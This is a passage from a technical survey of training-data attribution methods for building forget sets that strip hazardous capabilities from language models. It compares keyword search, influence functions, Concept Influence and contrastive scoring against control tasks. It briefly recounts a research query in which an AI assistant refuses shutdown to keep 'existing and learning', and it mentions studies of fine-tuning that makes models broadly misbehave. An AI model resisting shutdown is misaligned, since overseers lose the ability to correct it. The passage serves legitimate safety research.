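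One way to report the variation is the coefficient of variation, which *f-INE* (2025) calculates for each example by dividing the standard deviation of its score across seeds by the absolute value of the mean. A developer would look for documents with a high average score and a low coefficient. However, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) show in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that an example can drastically change the spread of results across training runs without changing their mean. An average could therefore hide a document that makes a few runs much more dangerous, which would matter for a hazardous capability.

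Stable scores can still be wrong, since a garbled page may have a huge gradient in every run and rank first each time. A real prerequisite may change rank between runs because other documents can take its place. Grouping similar documents reduces this problem somewhat. In *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, the stability of influence rankings across seeds and checkpoints rose from 0.85 for individual training tasks to 0.91 for the processes that generated them. The study also found that two methods can each be reproducible and still disagree about which data matter.

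The results of changing the model's size are harder to interpret. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that data influences models consistently across scale, but the document scores for Cohere's two models hardly correlated. If a document ranks high for the smaller model but not the larger one, the high rank could be an error, or the document could be a prerequisite that only the smaller model relied on. A kind of document that ranks high at both sizes is a better candidate for a prerequisite than any single document.

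The most direct test is to remove the documents and retrain. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) uses a version called the brittleness test, which deletes the top-ranked examples, retrains several times with different seeds and measures how much the output changes. To test a suspected prerequisite, a developer would delete a group of similar documents and compare the result with that of deleting random documents of the same length and source. A larger drop in the hazardous capability shows that the group mattered. Measuring performance on harmless tasks as well shows whether the effect was specific to the hazard.

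If the test shows no change, the documents may still be relevant, because other documents may teach the same thing. The test also takes a lot of compute, so in practice it would have to use a small model or a fine-tuning run, and the result might not carry over to the full model.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a page of broken characters and repeated menu text ranks in the top ten for hazardous chemistry, poetry and tax law. Both its content and its high rank across unrelated subjects suggest an error. Normalising should lower its rank, but new seeds probably won't. The sparsity rule will flag the page if the influence sits on one corrupted token, but may miss it if the influence comes from the menu text. If retraining without the page changes nothing, the score was wrong, but if it changes answers on every subject, the page was a real global influence, like the outliers among the digits.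 In either case, the page doesn't belong in a forget set for hazardous chemistry, although a developer might delete it to improve data quality.

An introductory chemistry chapter is harder to classify. Suppose it ranks high for both the hazardous questions and a school chemistry exam, still ranks high when the questions are in free-text form, and ranks low for poetry. This pattern suggests that the chapter ranks high because of the chemistry it teaches. Hundreds of other chapters may explain the same reactions, so the informative experiment is to delete all of these chapters together. If the hazardous and exam scores both fall, the chapters are a real prerequisite, and whether to delete them depends on how much ordinary chemistry the developer is willing to lose.

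A statistics script that fits a curve to measurements could rank high because the hazardous task involves analysing data, or because its columns of numbers resemble the layout of the questions. Code was prominent even for Ruis and colleagues' control queries, so its presence near the top proves little. A developer could separate the hazardous questions that require data analysis from those that require only recall. If the script influenced only the analysis questions, and still did so when their layout changed, that would suggest the model learned a useful method from it. Equal influence on both sets would suggest layout or some more general skill.

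### Documents that help with everything

A clear guide to English grammar that improves the model's answers on every subject is a prerequisite by the deletion test, and perhaps the most basic one, since the model has to be able to read a question to answer it. It is still a poor choice for a forget set, because deleting it would reduce the hazard only by making the whole model worse.

RelatIF demotes this guide just as it does a garbled page. The table below illustrates this with the invented corpus. It divides each document's hazard influence by its control influence, a rough stand-in for the document's typical effect, √S(z).

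| Documents | Hazard influence | Typical effect | Relative influence | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy outliers | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1–5 | 51–10,055 (tied) |
| Specialist hazardous papers | 2.0 | 0.1 | 20 | 6–15 | 1–10 |
| Advanced textbooks | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 16–55 | 11–50 |
| Introductory science | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 56–255 | 10,056–10,455 (tied) |
| Code | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 256–455 | 10,056–10,455 (tied) |
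| Everything else | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 1.0 | 456–10,455 | 51–10,055 (tied) |

The specialist papers rise to the top and the outliers no longer stand out. But introductory science and code fall to the bottom, below 10,000 documents that hardly affect the hazard. A grammar guide with a real influence of 3.0 on everything would get the same relative score as an outlier whose 3.0 is entirely error, because the calculation uses only the two estimates, and neither shows whether the effect is real. Subtracting influence on control tasks has the same limitation.

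The relative score also ignores the absolute size of a document's influence. A document with a hazard influence of 0.002 and a typical effect of 0.0001 would tie with the specialist papers at 20, although deleting it would achieve a thousandth as much as deleting one of them. Barshan and colleagues designed RelatIF to find training examples that explain a prediction to a user, where absolute size matters less. For a forget set, a developer needs both the relative score, to find documents specific to the hazard, and the original score, once checked for error, to estimate what deleting them would achieve.

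## Shared words and shared ideas in the ranking

A document can match a hazardous query because it contains the same rare terms, such as the name of a pathogen, or because it teaches the same idea in other words. Documents often do both, but some harmless ones share only the terms with the query, and some hazardous ones share only the idea.

| Document | Contains the query's rare terms | Teaches the method | Hazardous |
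|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist paper that names the pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specialist method text that never names it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public-health advice, or a history of an outbreak | Yes | No | No |
| Textbook chapter on the general technique | No | In part | No |

A ranking by shared terms puts the specialist paper and the public-health advice near the top. If a developer builds the forget set from this ranking, the model loses useful advice for almost no gain in safety, and the method text stays in the training data. A ranking by shared ideas puts the method text high and the advice low, but it also moves the textbook chapter up.

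### How keyword search scores a document

TF-IDF, a classic formula for searching text, gives rare words more weight than common ones. Grosse and colleagues used a version of its best-known variant, BM25. If n of the C documents in a corpus contain a term, the term's weight is

w = log((C − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1)

A document's score is the sum of the weights of the terms it shares with the query. In a corpus of one million documents, a pathogen's name that occurs in 100 of them has a weight of 9.2 (using natural logarithms), while a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7. Mentioning the pathogen once therefore adds as much to the score as sharing 13 such common words, and a travel warning that names the pathogen gets the same 9.2 as a laboratory protocol that does.

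Keyword blocklists for filtering training data can also catch harmless documents that share words with the target texts. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* includes "immune complexes" and "subclinical case", which also appear in ordinary medical writing. The one in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is designed to catch texts about misaligned AI, but it also catches documents on science, software and government.

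### Small models match words, large models match themes

A document can also get a high influence score because it shares words with the query. When Grosse and colleagues compared models of 810 million and 52 billion parameters in 2023, the smaller model's rankings often looked like keyword search results.

In one query, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down because it wants to "continue existing and learning". For the smaller model, the top 20 sequences all shared short strings of tokens with the query but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about a coalition government that had lost its right to "continue existing". For the larger model, the top sequence came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

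Mathematics and code gave similar results. For a word problem about a girl selling clips, an influential sequence for the smaller model was a legal text about the clips that secure an elevator. The larger model's top two sequences were a trigonometry solution and an explanation of how to average the number of friends in a group. Grosse and colleagues also tested a search algorithm with its variables renamed A, B, C and so on. The example sequence for the smaller model repeated those letters, while the larger model's top sequences included the same algorithm in another programming language.

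The larger models also matched ideas across languages. Grosse and colleagues took the English sequences that most influenced the shutdown query and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of it. The influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size. An English keyword search could therefore miss documents in other languages that contribute to a large model's hazardous capabilities, and a small model's influence scores could rank those documents low.

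Simple factual queries, such as how economists measure inflation, were an exception, because their top sequences contained the relevant keywords at both model sizes. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the middle third of the layers gave the most thematic matches, and the upper and lower thirds gave matches with clear word overlap. A sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer, so a text that gives the answer first can score near zero even if it has the right words and idea.

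These comparisons rest on a few queries, and Grosse and colleagues illustrate them with selected sequences. If the pattern holds, it is a problem for developers who score documents with a small model to filter a larger model's training data. The small model could rank pages that merely name the hazard near the top and place the documents from which the large model learns the method far down.

### Keyword filters before an influence ranking

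To avoid calculating a gradient for every document, Grosse and colleagues first tried TF-IDF to pick 10,000 candidate sequences for each query. They warn that this "significantly biases the results", because it discards sequences that share an idea with the query but few words. It also makes queries hard to compare, since two queries may have different top sequences only because TF-IDF selected different candidates. They estimated that, for most queries, scanning about 5 million unfiltered sequences would find as many highly influential ones as TF-IDF filtering did.

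More recent work supports the warning. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters. The methods belong to four families, which compare documents by word overlap, text embeddings from a separate model, the fine-tuned model's internal states, or gradients. They tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two random documents another method would rank higher, a test where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family, and between families it exceeded 65% only for word overlap paired with embeddings.

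A keyword filter discards many documents that a gradient method would have ranked high. Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing a low-compute filter from the same family as the compute-intensive method that follows it. They also found that BM25 matches often came from repeated instructions and prompt templates. The study measured agreement between methods on fine-tuning data, so it does not show which family is right or how much the families would disagree about pretraining data.

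### Stating a fact and changing the prediction

Keyword search is hard to beat for finding documents that state a fact. Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar on factual queries with BM25, a keyword-search method, and with Gecko, a text-embedding model that can match passages by meaning.

The first measure is how high a method ranks passages that state the fact. It is scored by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first such passage. A method scores 1 if such a passage is always first, and 0.5 if the highest-ranked one is always second. The second measure is the extra-training-step test from the previous section, which shows how much a passage raises the probability of the right answer.

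| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Queries with a fact-stating passage in the top ten | Average gain in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding statements of the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the prediction about two and a half times as much. In a separate experiment on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, while TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%. Gecko matches passages by meaning, and its low gain suggests that this is not enough to find influential ones.

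Even when TrackStar's top passages did not state the fact, many shared words with the query. Across all queries, 62% of its top passages contained at least part of the answer. When Chang and colleagues asked where Alemayehu Shumye had died, the top passage was about a political scientist whose first name was also Alemayehu. Such a passage may train the model to associate the name with Ethiopia, which would help it predict Addis Ababa. Other passages supplied a step in an inference. For a question about a writer's native language, one such passage said that he was born in Amsterdam.

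Deleting documents that state a fact may still help. A passage that the model has already learned well will have little effect in this test, even if the model first learned the fact from it. Chang and colleagues suspect that this happens with very common facts. They also found that TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained on more data, so the gap may be smaller in today's models.

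BM25's advantage also depends on the evidence using the query's words. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. In the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, BM25 then retrieved 31% of the supporting evidence in its top 50 results, and a gradient-similarity method retrieved 63%. For hazardous knowledge, this favours keyword search when documents use standard names, and gradient methods when they use code names or describe a technique without stating its purpose.

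### Replacing the query with a concept

A single hazardous query contains incidental words, and a document can get a high influence score for matching them. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Concept Influence* by measuring a document's influence on a concept inside the model instead of on the probability of one answer.

As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in the space of these activations that corresponds to a concept, for example by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates texts with the concept from texts without it. If v is that direction and a(x) the activations on a test text x, the strength of the concept is

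f(x) = vᵀa(x)

Concept Influence puts the gradient of this quantity where the query gradient used to be:

I(z) = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A document now scores high if training on it would strengthen the concept. The test text still affects the score, because the gradient is computed on that text, but a document no longer scores higher for making the exact words of one answer more likely.

Cheaper methods based on probes follow from two simplifications. Let J(x) be the matrix that records how the activations on x change with each parameter, and let g(z) be the gradient of the document's loss with respect to its own activations. By the chain rule,

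∇f(x) = J(x)ᵀv and ∇L(z) = J(z)ᵀg(z)

Replacing H with the identity matrix drops the curvature, which makes the method first-order:

I(z) ≈ −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ g(z)

Replacing J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity as well removes the test text from the calculation:

I(z) ≈ −vᵀg(z)

The vector −g(z) is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training text more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by taking the activations on the training example's response and subtracting those on the response the model itself would have given. Projecting that difference onto v gives an existing method called Projection Difference. Leaving out the model's own response gives Vector Filter, which measures only how strongly the training example activates the concept. Vector Filter can therefore give a high score to text that the model would have produced anyway, even though training on that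 text would hardly change the model.

These are drastic simplifications, so the faster methods need experimental support. On 1,000 examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds and Projection Difference took 142. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and ordinary influence functions took 1,161, not counting the time to compute the curvature.

### What the concept experiments found

Kowal and colleagues used harmful behaviour as a proxy rather than studying hazardous knowledge directly. They fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on four datasets, each half benign and half bad: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly in general. They then removed the top-ranked examples, retrained, and had another language model rate the retrained models for traits such as "evil" on a scale of 0 to 100.

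For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence worked better than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The methods that need less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions. On the arithmetic data, which has no obvious connection to evil behaviour, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely.

The clearest evidence about shared words comes from a query about how to take revenge. The model's violent answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by topic using a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into interpretable features. Ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences near the top, while Concept Influence ranked historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality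 there.

In that dataset, almost all the examples about slavery and oppression were from the bad half. A general pretraining corpus would also include history textbooks and museum websites on the same topic. The experiment therefore shows that Concept Influence can ignore incidental words, but not whether it would separate hateful texts about slavery from scholarly ones. When Kowal and colleagues removed whole topics at a time, Concept Influence was clearly more precise than influence functions only after they had removed about half of the data. A forget set for hazardous knowledge would normally be a far smaller share of the corpus.

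Using activations does not guarantee a match by meaning either. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model represents a text as closer to a paraphrase or to a text that shares its words but means something else. Both pretrained and instruction-tuned models sometimes placed it closer to the text that shared its words.

### Whether matching by idea brings in more harmless documents

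Jiao and colleagues came closest to testing this, using unsafe chat behaviour as the proxy. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and ranked them all by their similarity to, or influence on, other unsafe examples. They then added safe lookalikes, such as refusals of harmful requests. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every unsafe example ranks above every safe one.

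With an 8-billion-parameter model, adding the lookalikes lowered the score from 0.989 to 0.585 for a method that compares activations, and from 0.627 to 0.372 for LESS, a gradient method. The score for WildGuard, a classifier that judges content directly, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. So harmless documents that resemble hazardous ones get into these rankings in large numbers. But a refusal shares both words and subject with the request it refuses, so we can't tell whether the shared words or the shared subject caused this.

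Schoenegger and Roth found that gradient, activation and embedding methods often grouped safety refusals with examples about a model's knowledge cutoff date. Shared words are an unlikely explanation because the topics are unrelated, but the responses follow a similar pattern.

Matching by idea probably replaces public-health pages with textbooks, and deleting textbooks does more damage to the model. The total number of harmless documents may rise or fall, depending on the hazard. It may fall for a famous pathogen, because matching by idea would skip news stories and health pages that mention it, possibly thousands of them. It may rise for a general laboratory skill, which may appear in thousands of textbooks that matching by idea would add.

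A direct test would start with a corpus with expert labels for the four kinds of document in the table at the start of this section. Researchers would train a model on the corpus and rank the documents by BM25, by influence and by Concept Influence. They would then go down each ranking until they had passed, say, eight of ten hazardous documents, and count the harmless ones along the way. If they reach that point after 40 documents in one ranking and 200 in another, the counts are 32 and 192. Repeating the test with larger models would show whether the count rises as matching becomes more abstract.

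To separate the effect of shared words from that of shared ideas, researchers could replace the hazard's name with an invented word in the documents but not in the queries, then retrain and score again. Documents that ranked high only because of the name should fall. Researchers could also remove every document that names the hazard and rank the rest. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took this approach to grammar, using hand-written filters to remove direct examples of each rule. Those filters can miss direct examples, and the study's model had only 67 million parameters, so its matches may differ from a larger model's.

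## Scoring documents against harmless control tasks

Textbooks rank high for a hazardous capability partly because they help with so much else, and a developer can use this to tell them from specialist papers. The method is to score every document a second time on a harmless control task and subtract. If C_h(z) is a document's capability score for the hazard and C_c(z) its score for the control task, its contrastive score is

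D(z) = C_h(z) − w × C_c(z)

The weight w determines how much hazardous influence one unit of harmless influence cancels. With w = 1, the score estimates how far the document widens the gap between the average log-probability of the hazardous answers and that of the control answers. The subtraction costs very little, because one can combine the average query gradients ḡ_h and ḡ_c before scoring any documents:

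D(z) = −(ḡ_h − w ḡ_c)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The table below applies four weights to the invented corpus. The last three rows describe the forget set made up of every document with a positive score.

| Documents | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy outliers | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Specialist hazardous papers | 1.95 | 1.91 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Advanced textbooks | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
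| Introductory science | 0.04 | −0.008 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| Code | 0.02 | −0.004 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Everything else | 0.00075 | 0.00015 | 0 | −0.0015 |
| *Documents selected* | 10,455 | 10,055 | 50 | 10 |
| *Share of hazard influence* | 100% | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| *Share of control influence* | 100% | 54% | 16% | 1% |

With a weight of 1, the forget set contains the ten specialist papers and the 40 advanced textbooks, which together hold 40% of the hazard influence. The top 50 documents by hazard influence alone would be the five outliers, the ten papers and 35 of the textbooks. These hold 52.5% of the hazard influence, but 15 points of that come from the outliers, whose scores are errors. They also hold about 34% of the control influence, twice as much as the first set.

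The outliers drop out only because their two scores are exactly equal and the weight is exactly 1. With a weight of 0.9, they rank above the textbooks. Real scores also contain errors, which subtraction can add together. If each of an outlier's scores were off by about 0.3, independently of the other, the difference would be off by about √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, twice the textbooks' score. Removing the outliers first, by normalising the gradients, is safer than relying on subtraction to cancel them.

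### Ratios, standardised scores and projection

When a document's control influence is positive, its contrastive score is positive exactly when C_h/C_c is greater than w. Keeping documents with positive scores is therefore the same as ranking them by this ratio and cutting at w. The forget set shrinks in jumps as w increases because the ratio is 20 for the specialist papers, 1.7 for the textbooks, 1 for the outliers and the bulk of the corpus, and 0.83 for introductory science and code.

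The difference is more useful than the ratio for ordering the selected documents, because it reflects the absolute size of a document's influence. The ratio doesn't reflect that size, and neither does RelatIF's score. Ratios are also unstable when the control influence is near zero. A hazard influence of 0.01 gives a ratio of 10 if the control influence is 0.001, and −10 if it is −0.001.

Subtraction can also overrate documents with negative control influence. A document with a hazard influence of 0 and a control influence of −0.2 gets a contrastive score of 0.2, the same as the textbooks, although deleting it wouldn't change the hazardous capability. So a developer should also require the hazard influence itself to be positive.

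The two sets of scores may be on different scales, for instance because one set of answers is longer. A common remedy is to standardise each set, by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ, before taking the difference:

(C_h − μ_h)/σ_h − (C_c − μ_c)/σ_c = (1/σ_h) × [C_h − (σ_h/σ_c) × C_c − constant]

The standardised difference is a contrastive score with a weight of σ_h/σ_c and a shifted zero. In the invented corpus the weight is 0.096/0.070, or about 1.37. This weight is suspect because the five outliers supply almost half the variance of the hazard scores and most of the variance of the control scores. Standardised differences still put the specialist papers and textbooks at the top, so they are good for ranking. But their sign means little, because the shift lifts the 10,000 ordinary documents just above zero, and keeping positive scores would select 10,050 documents.

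Projection removes from the hazard gradient whatever it shares with the control gradient. It subtracts β ḡ_c, where

β = ḡ_hᵀ H⁻¹ ḡ_c / ḡ_cᵀ H⁻¹ ḡ_c

With this β, a small parameter step along the remaining direction, H⁻¹(ḡ_h − β ḡ_c), leaves the control answers unchanged to a first approximation. Each document's score becomes C_h − β C_c, so projecting out a single control gradient gives the contrastive score, with a weight that depends on how much the tasks overlap. If the two gradients are equally long and have a cosine of 0.8 (both measured with H⁻¹), the weight is 0.8, and every document in the invented corpus keeps a positive score. Projection differs from the contrastive score when a developer removes many control gradients separately, because each gets its own weight. Removing enough of them may leave little of the hazard gradient.

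TrackStar has a softer version of this built in. Chang and colleagues found that passages imitating the layout of the task kept turning up near the top. They therefore mixed the curvature matrix estimated from training documents with one estimated from the evaluation queries:

R = λ R_eval + (1 − λ) R_train

Multiplying by the inverse of R shrinks directions that many queries share, because those directions have large values in R_eval. But hazardous queries may share knowledge as well as layout, so a developer who wanted to discount only general skills would do better to estimate R_eval from control queries.

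The closest control is the same question with a wrong answer. *Under the Influence* uses such pairs and subtracts a document's influence on a false statement (such as one that names the wrong capital for a country) from its influence on the true one. The effects of wording, layout and subject should then mostly cancel. Applied to hazardous questions, this method would lower the ranking of multiple-choice exercises but not of textbooks that teach the right answer.

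### Social reasoning against science

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, the published version of their work on science and social questions, used contrasts to map which parts of a corpus support which abilities. Social reasoning is the proxy here, and nothing in the study concerns hazardous knowledge. Their four tests vary the subject and the type of ability separately:

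| | Social | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | SocialIQA | ARC-Challenge |
| Knowledge | MMLU Social Sciences | MMLU STEM |

As before, they grouped 5.68 million documents into 576 combinations of topic and format, which they call bins, and averaged the documents' influence on OLMo3-7B within each bin. They then standardised each test's averages and subtracted one test's values from another's.

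Across the bins, SocialIQA's profile correlated only weakly with those of the other tests, at 0.22 with ARC-Challenge, 0.09 with MMLU STEM and 0.06 with MMLU Social Sciences. Matlin and colleagues report correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 among those three tests in their main text, but their figure captions start the range at 0.53. The lower value fits better with a summary statistic in the same paper that implies an average of about 0.64. With either range, the knowledge tests and the science reasoning test draw on similar text, while social reasoning draws on different text.

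These correlations matter for choosing a control, because the variance of the difference between two standardised profiles is 2(1 − r). Subtraction leaves a variance of 0.4 at a correlation of 0.8, and 1.8 at a correlation of 0.1, so a control cancels most of the profile only if it draws on similar text. A test's subject is a poor guide to this similarity, since the two social tests had the lowest correlation of all.

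The contrast between social and scientific topics was larger for reasoning than for knowledge. The largest gap for any topic was 0.91 standard deviations between the two reasoning tests (for literature) and 0.63 between the two knowledge tests (for software development). Software development favoured science in both comparisons.

One bin, customer-support text about literature, changed sign between benchmarks. It consists mostly of short book-club questions and answers, and it scored +16.0 for SocialIQA, −1.9 for ARC-Challenge, −5.8 for MMLU STEM and −7.3 for MMLU Social Sciences. Matlin and colleagues explain that a negative value means the bin's gradients oppose those of the test, not that the text is harmful. The bin contains only about 34,000 documents in a corpus of more than a billion.

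A contrastive score can mislead. Matlin and colleagues also compared each bin's influence on questions the model answered correctly with its influence on those it got wrong. For ARC-Challenge, the book-club bin had the largest difference, +6.0, even though its influence was below average on both the questions answered correctly (−0.8) and those answered incorrectly (−6.8). A forget set chosen by contrastive score alone would include a bin or document like this.

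Matlin and colleagues worked with bins of documents because they judged the scores of single documents too noisy to support claims on their own. Averaging 10,000 documents cuts independent errors by a factor of √10,000, or 100, but does not reduce errors the documents share, such as those caused by a layout that resembles the test's. Their unlearning experiments clearly supported the map only for social reasoning, and the map differed for models trained on other corpora.

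Bins are too coarse for choosing a forget set. Academic writing on science and technology forms a single bin of 44 million documents, so a specialist hazardous paper would be grouped with a huge amount of ordinary research. A high contrast is better treated as a reason to search the bin with a finer-grained method.

### IF-Guide and toxic text

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) adopted a contrastive score after ordinary influence functions worked poorly for finding the training text that makes a model produce toxic language. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to score each document's average influence on a set of toxic completions. Then they deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained. Deleting up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half lowered it by 33%, but perplexity, which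 measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 21%, and accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13%.

High-influence documents were often full of common, harmless tokens such as punctuation and the word "the", so IF-Guide subtracts influence on non-toxic completions, with a weight of 1. It also scores each token separately, so that it can flag one toxic paragraph in a long document without flagging the rest.

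Selecting tokens by their contrastive scores alone still did not work, so IF-Guide marks the top 1% of tokens and ranks documents by how many marked tokens they contain and how high those tokens score. This favours documents where toxic influence is dense. Starting with the top-ranked document, it collects the marked tokens and their immediate neighbours until it has 2% of the corpus. It keeps these tokens in the training data but reverses their part of the loss, so that training makes the model less likely to produce them.

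The results below are for a model with a billion parameters. For each prompt, Coalson and colleagues generated 25 continuations and had a classifier rate them from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Word-prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.585 | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Word filter | 0.458 | 44.8% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
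| Toxicity classifier | 0.375 | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

Coalson and colleagues' IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than either filter did, but it also reduced fluency more. It is unclear how much of the difference in toxicity is due to the subtraction. The filters replaced toxic documents with clean ones, while IF-Guide trained the model against toxic tokens, and that alone could explain a large part of the difference. Coalson and colleagues also used the same classifier to choose the toxic queries and to rate the continuations. When they rated the continuations with a different classifier, built to detect implicit toxicity, IF-Guide's advantage over the toxicity filter was smaller but still large. Toxicity was 0.245 with IF-Guide, 0.404 with the toxicity filter and 0.548 without filtering.

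Small models selected the tokens nearly as well as large ones. Changing the scoring model's size changed the average worst-case toxicity by at most 0.044. This is encouraging for developers who can't afford to score a corpus with a large model, but it may not hold for hazardous knowledge. A toxic phrase is toxic wherever it occurs, and a small model can recognise it from the words. Non-toxic text is also an easy control, since it shares grammar and subject matter with toxic text and nobody needs the toxic part.

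He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found similar evidence in chat models. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, they ranked fine-tuning data by its effect on a model's safety. Similarity to harmful examples alone gave a poor ranking, and subtracting similarity to safe responses made it much better.

### DABUF: using a classifier to choose the target

A developer can also try to choose queries with less harmless content in them, instead of subtracting that content afterwards. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, object that moderation classifiers take a lot of computation to train and recognise only the categories of harm they were built for. Their method, DABUF, still uses a classifier, followed by a human check, to pick out a small set of clearly unsafe examples. It then uses attribution to find training data that resembles or influences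 those examples. The classifier doesn't need to recognise every kind of unsafe document, as long as it finds enough good examples to serve as the target.

Even a well-chosen target contains harmless words. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* separates the tokens that make a text unsafe from neutral ones, such as stop words and benign facts, that the text needs to be fluent. The neutral tokens make attribution noisy, so the paper proposes suppressing them in both the target and the training data. With this change, attribution outperformed the leading methods, mostly classifiers, at finding jailbreak examples and gender bias.

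Detecting unsafe training examples is slightly different from finding the ones that most affect the model's safety. Jiao and colleagues removed 30 training examples chosen by either the attribution method LESS or the classifier WildGuard, then retrained the model. Removing LESS's choices made the model safer than removing WildGuard's, at least when the data contained no safe lookalikes. When the data did contain lookalikes, WildGuard was much better at detecting the unsafe examples. Combining the two methods makes sense for hazardous knowledge too, because a classifier can judge whether a document is dangerous and attribution can estimate whether the model learned anything from it.

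### Poetry or biology as the control

The hardest choice is the control task. The next table gives invented scores for four documents on four-option questions about hazardous biology and on two possible controls. One control asks the model to continue poems, and the other asks it four-option questions about general biology. The weight is 1.

| Document | Hazard | Poetry | General biology | Hazard minus poetry | Hazard minus biology |
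|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar guide | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple-choice exercises | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Biology textbook | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.1 |
| Specialist hazardous paper | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.99 | 1.7 |

Each control protects the grammar guide and leaves the specialist paper in the forget set. Only the biology control protects the textbook. It also protects the exercises, because its questions have the same format as the hazardous questions.

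A control can also be too close to the hazardous capability. If the control were vaccine research, the specialist paper might have an influence of 1.9 on it and a contrastive score of only 0.1. The developer may want that result if the paper is dual-use and vaccine researchers are important users. But choosing vaccine research merely because questions about it were easy to find would be a serious mistake. Choosing a control, like choosing a retain set, amounts to deciding which knowledge the model should keep, and the developer has to make that decision because attribution doesn't measure which knowledge is worth keeping.

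Using several controls helps only if the developer combines them carefully. Suppose the textbook has an influence of 0.5 on the hazardous capability, 0.6 on biology, and none on nine other controls. Its average control influence is 0.06, so its contrastive score is 0.44 and it goes into the forget set. Subtracting the highest control influence instead gives −0.1, which keeps it out. But the highest of ten noisy scores tends to be too high, so this rule would also keep some documents out by accident.

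### Prerequisites that cancel out

With a well-matched control, a document that helps equally with the hazardous task and the control task scores zero, so it stays in the training data however much it contributes to the hazard.

Deleting shared knowledge is a poor choice because it harms the harmless task about as much as the hazardous one. In the invented corpus, introductory science holds 20% of the hazard influence and 30% of the control influence, so a developer who deleted it would damage ordinary science ability more than the hazardous capability. If a hazardous task needs both general and specialist knowledge, removing the specialist part may be enough to block it.

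The contrastive score arguably leaves a gap because it gives zero to a prerequisite with an influence of 0.5 on both the hazardous and control tasks, the same score as an ordinary web page with 0.0015 on both. In the invented corpus, 60% of the hazard influence lies outside the 50 selected documents, and only a quarter of that is error from the outliers. An attacker might also paste a paper into the prompt to supply the missing specialist knowledge, and need the model only for the general skill that the contrastive score protects. A capable model may also be able to work out some specialist steps from textbooks.

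A weight of 1 is a value judgement, because it treats a unit of lost ability on the control task and a unit of remaining hazard as equally bad. Someone who thinks a biological attack would be catastrophic might choose a weight of 0.5. At that weight, introductory science has a positive score, but so does everything else in the corpus.

The disagreement is partly empirical, since it depends on how much of the hazardous capability remains without the specialist documents. A developer could retrain without them and test the model with and without specialist papers in the prompt. If the hazardous score is low in both cases, it was right to keep the textbooks. If it is high in either case, using the contrastive score has left documents in the training data that the capability depends on.

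For a general-purpose model, the contrastive score seems right for choosing which documents to delete, but not for estimating the remaining danger, which depends on the original hazard influence. A programming assistant, by contrast, has little use for advanced biology, so its developer could leave biology out of the control task and delete the textbooks along with the papers.

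## How concentrated influence is, and how large the forget set becomes

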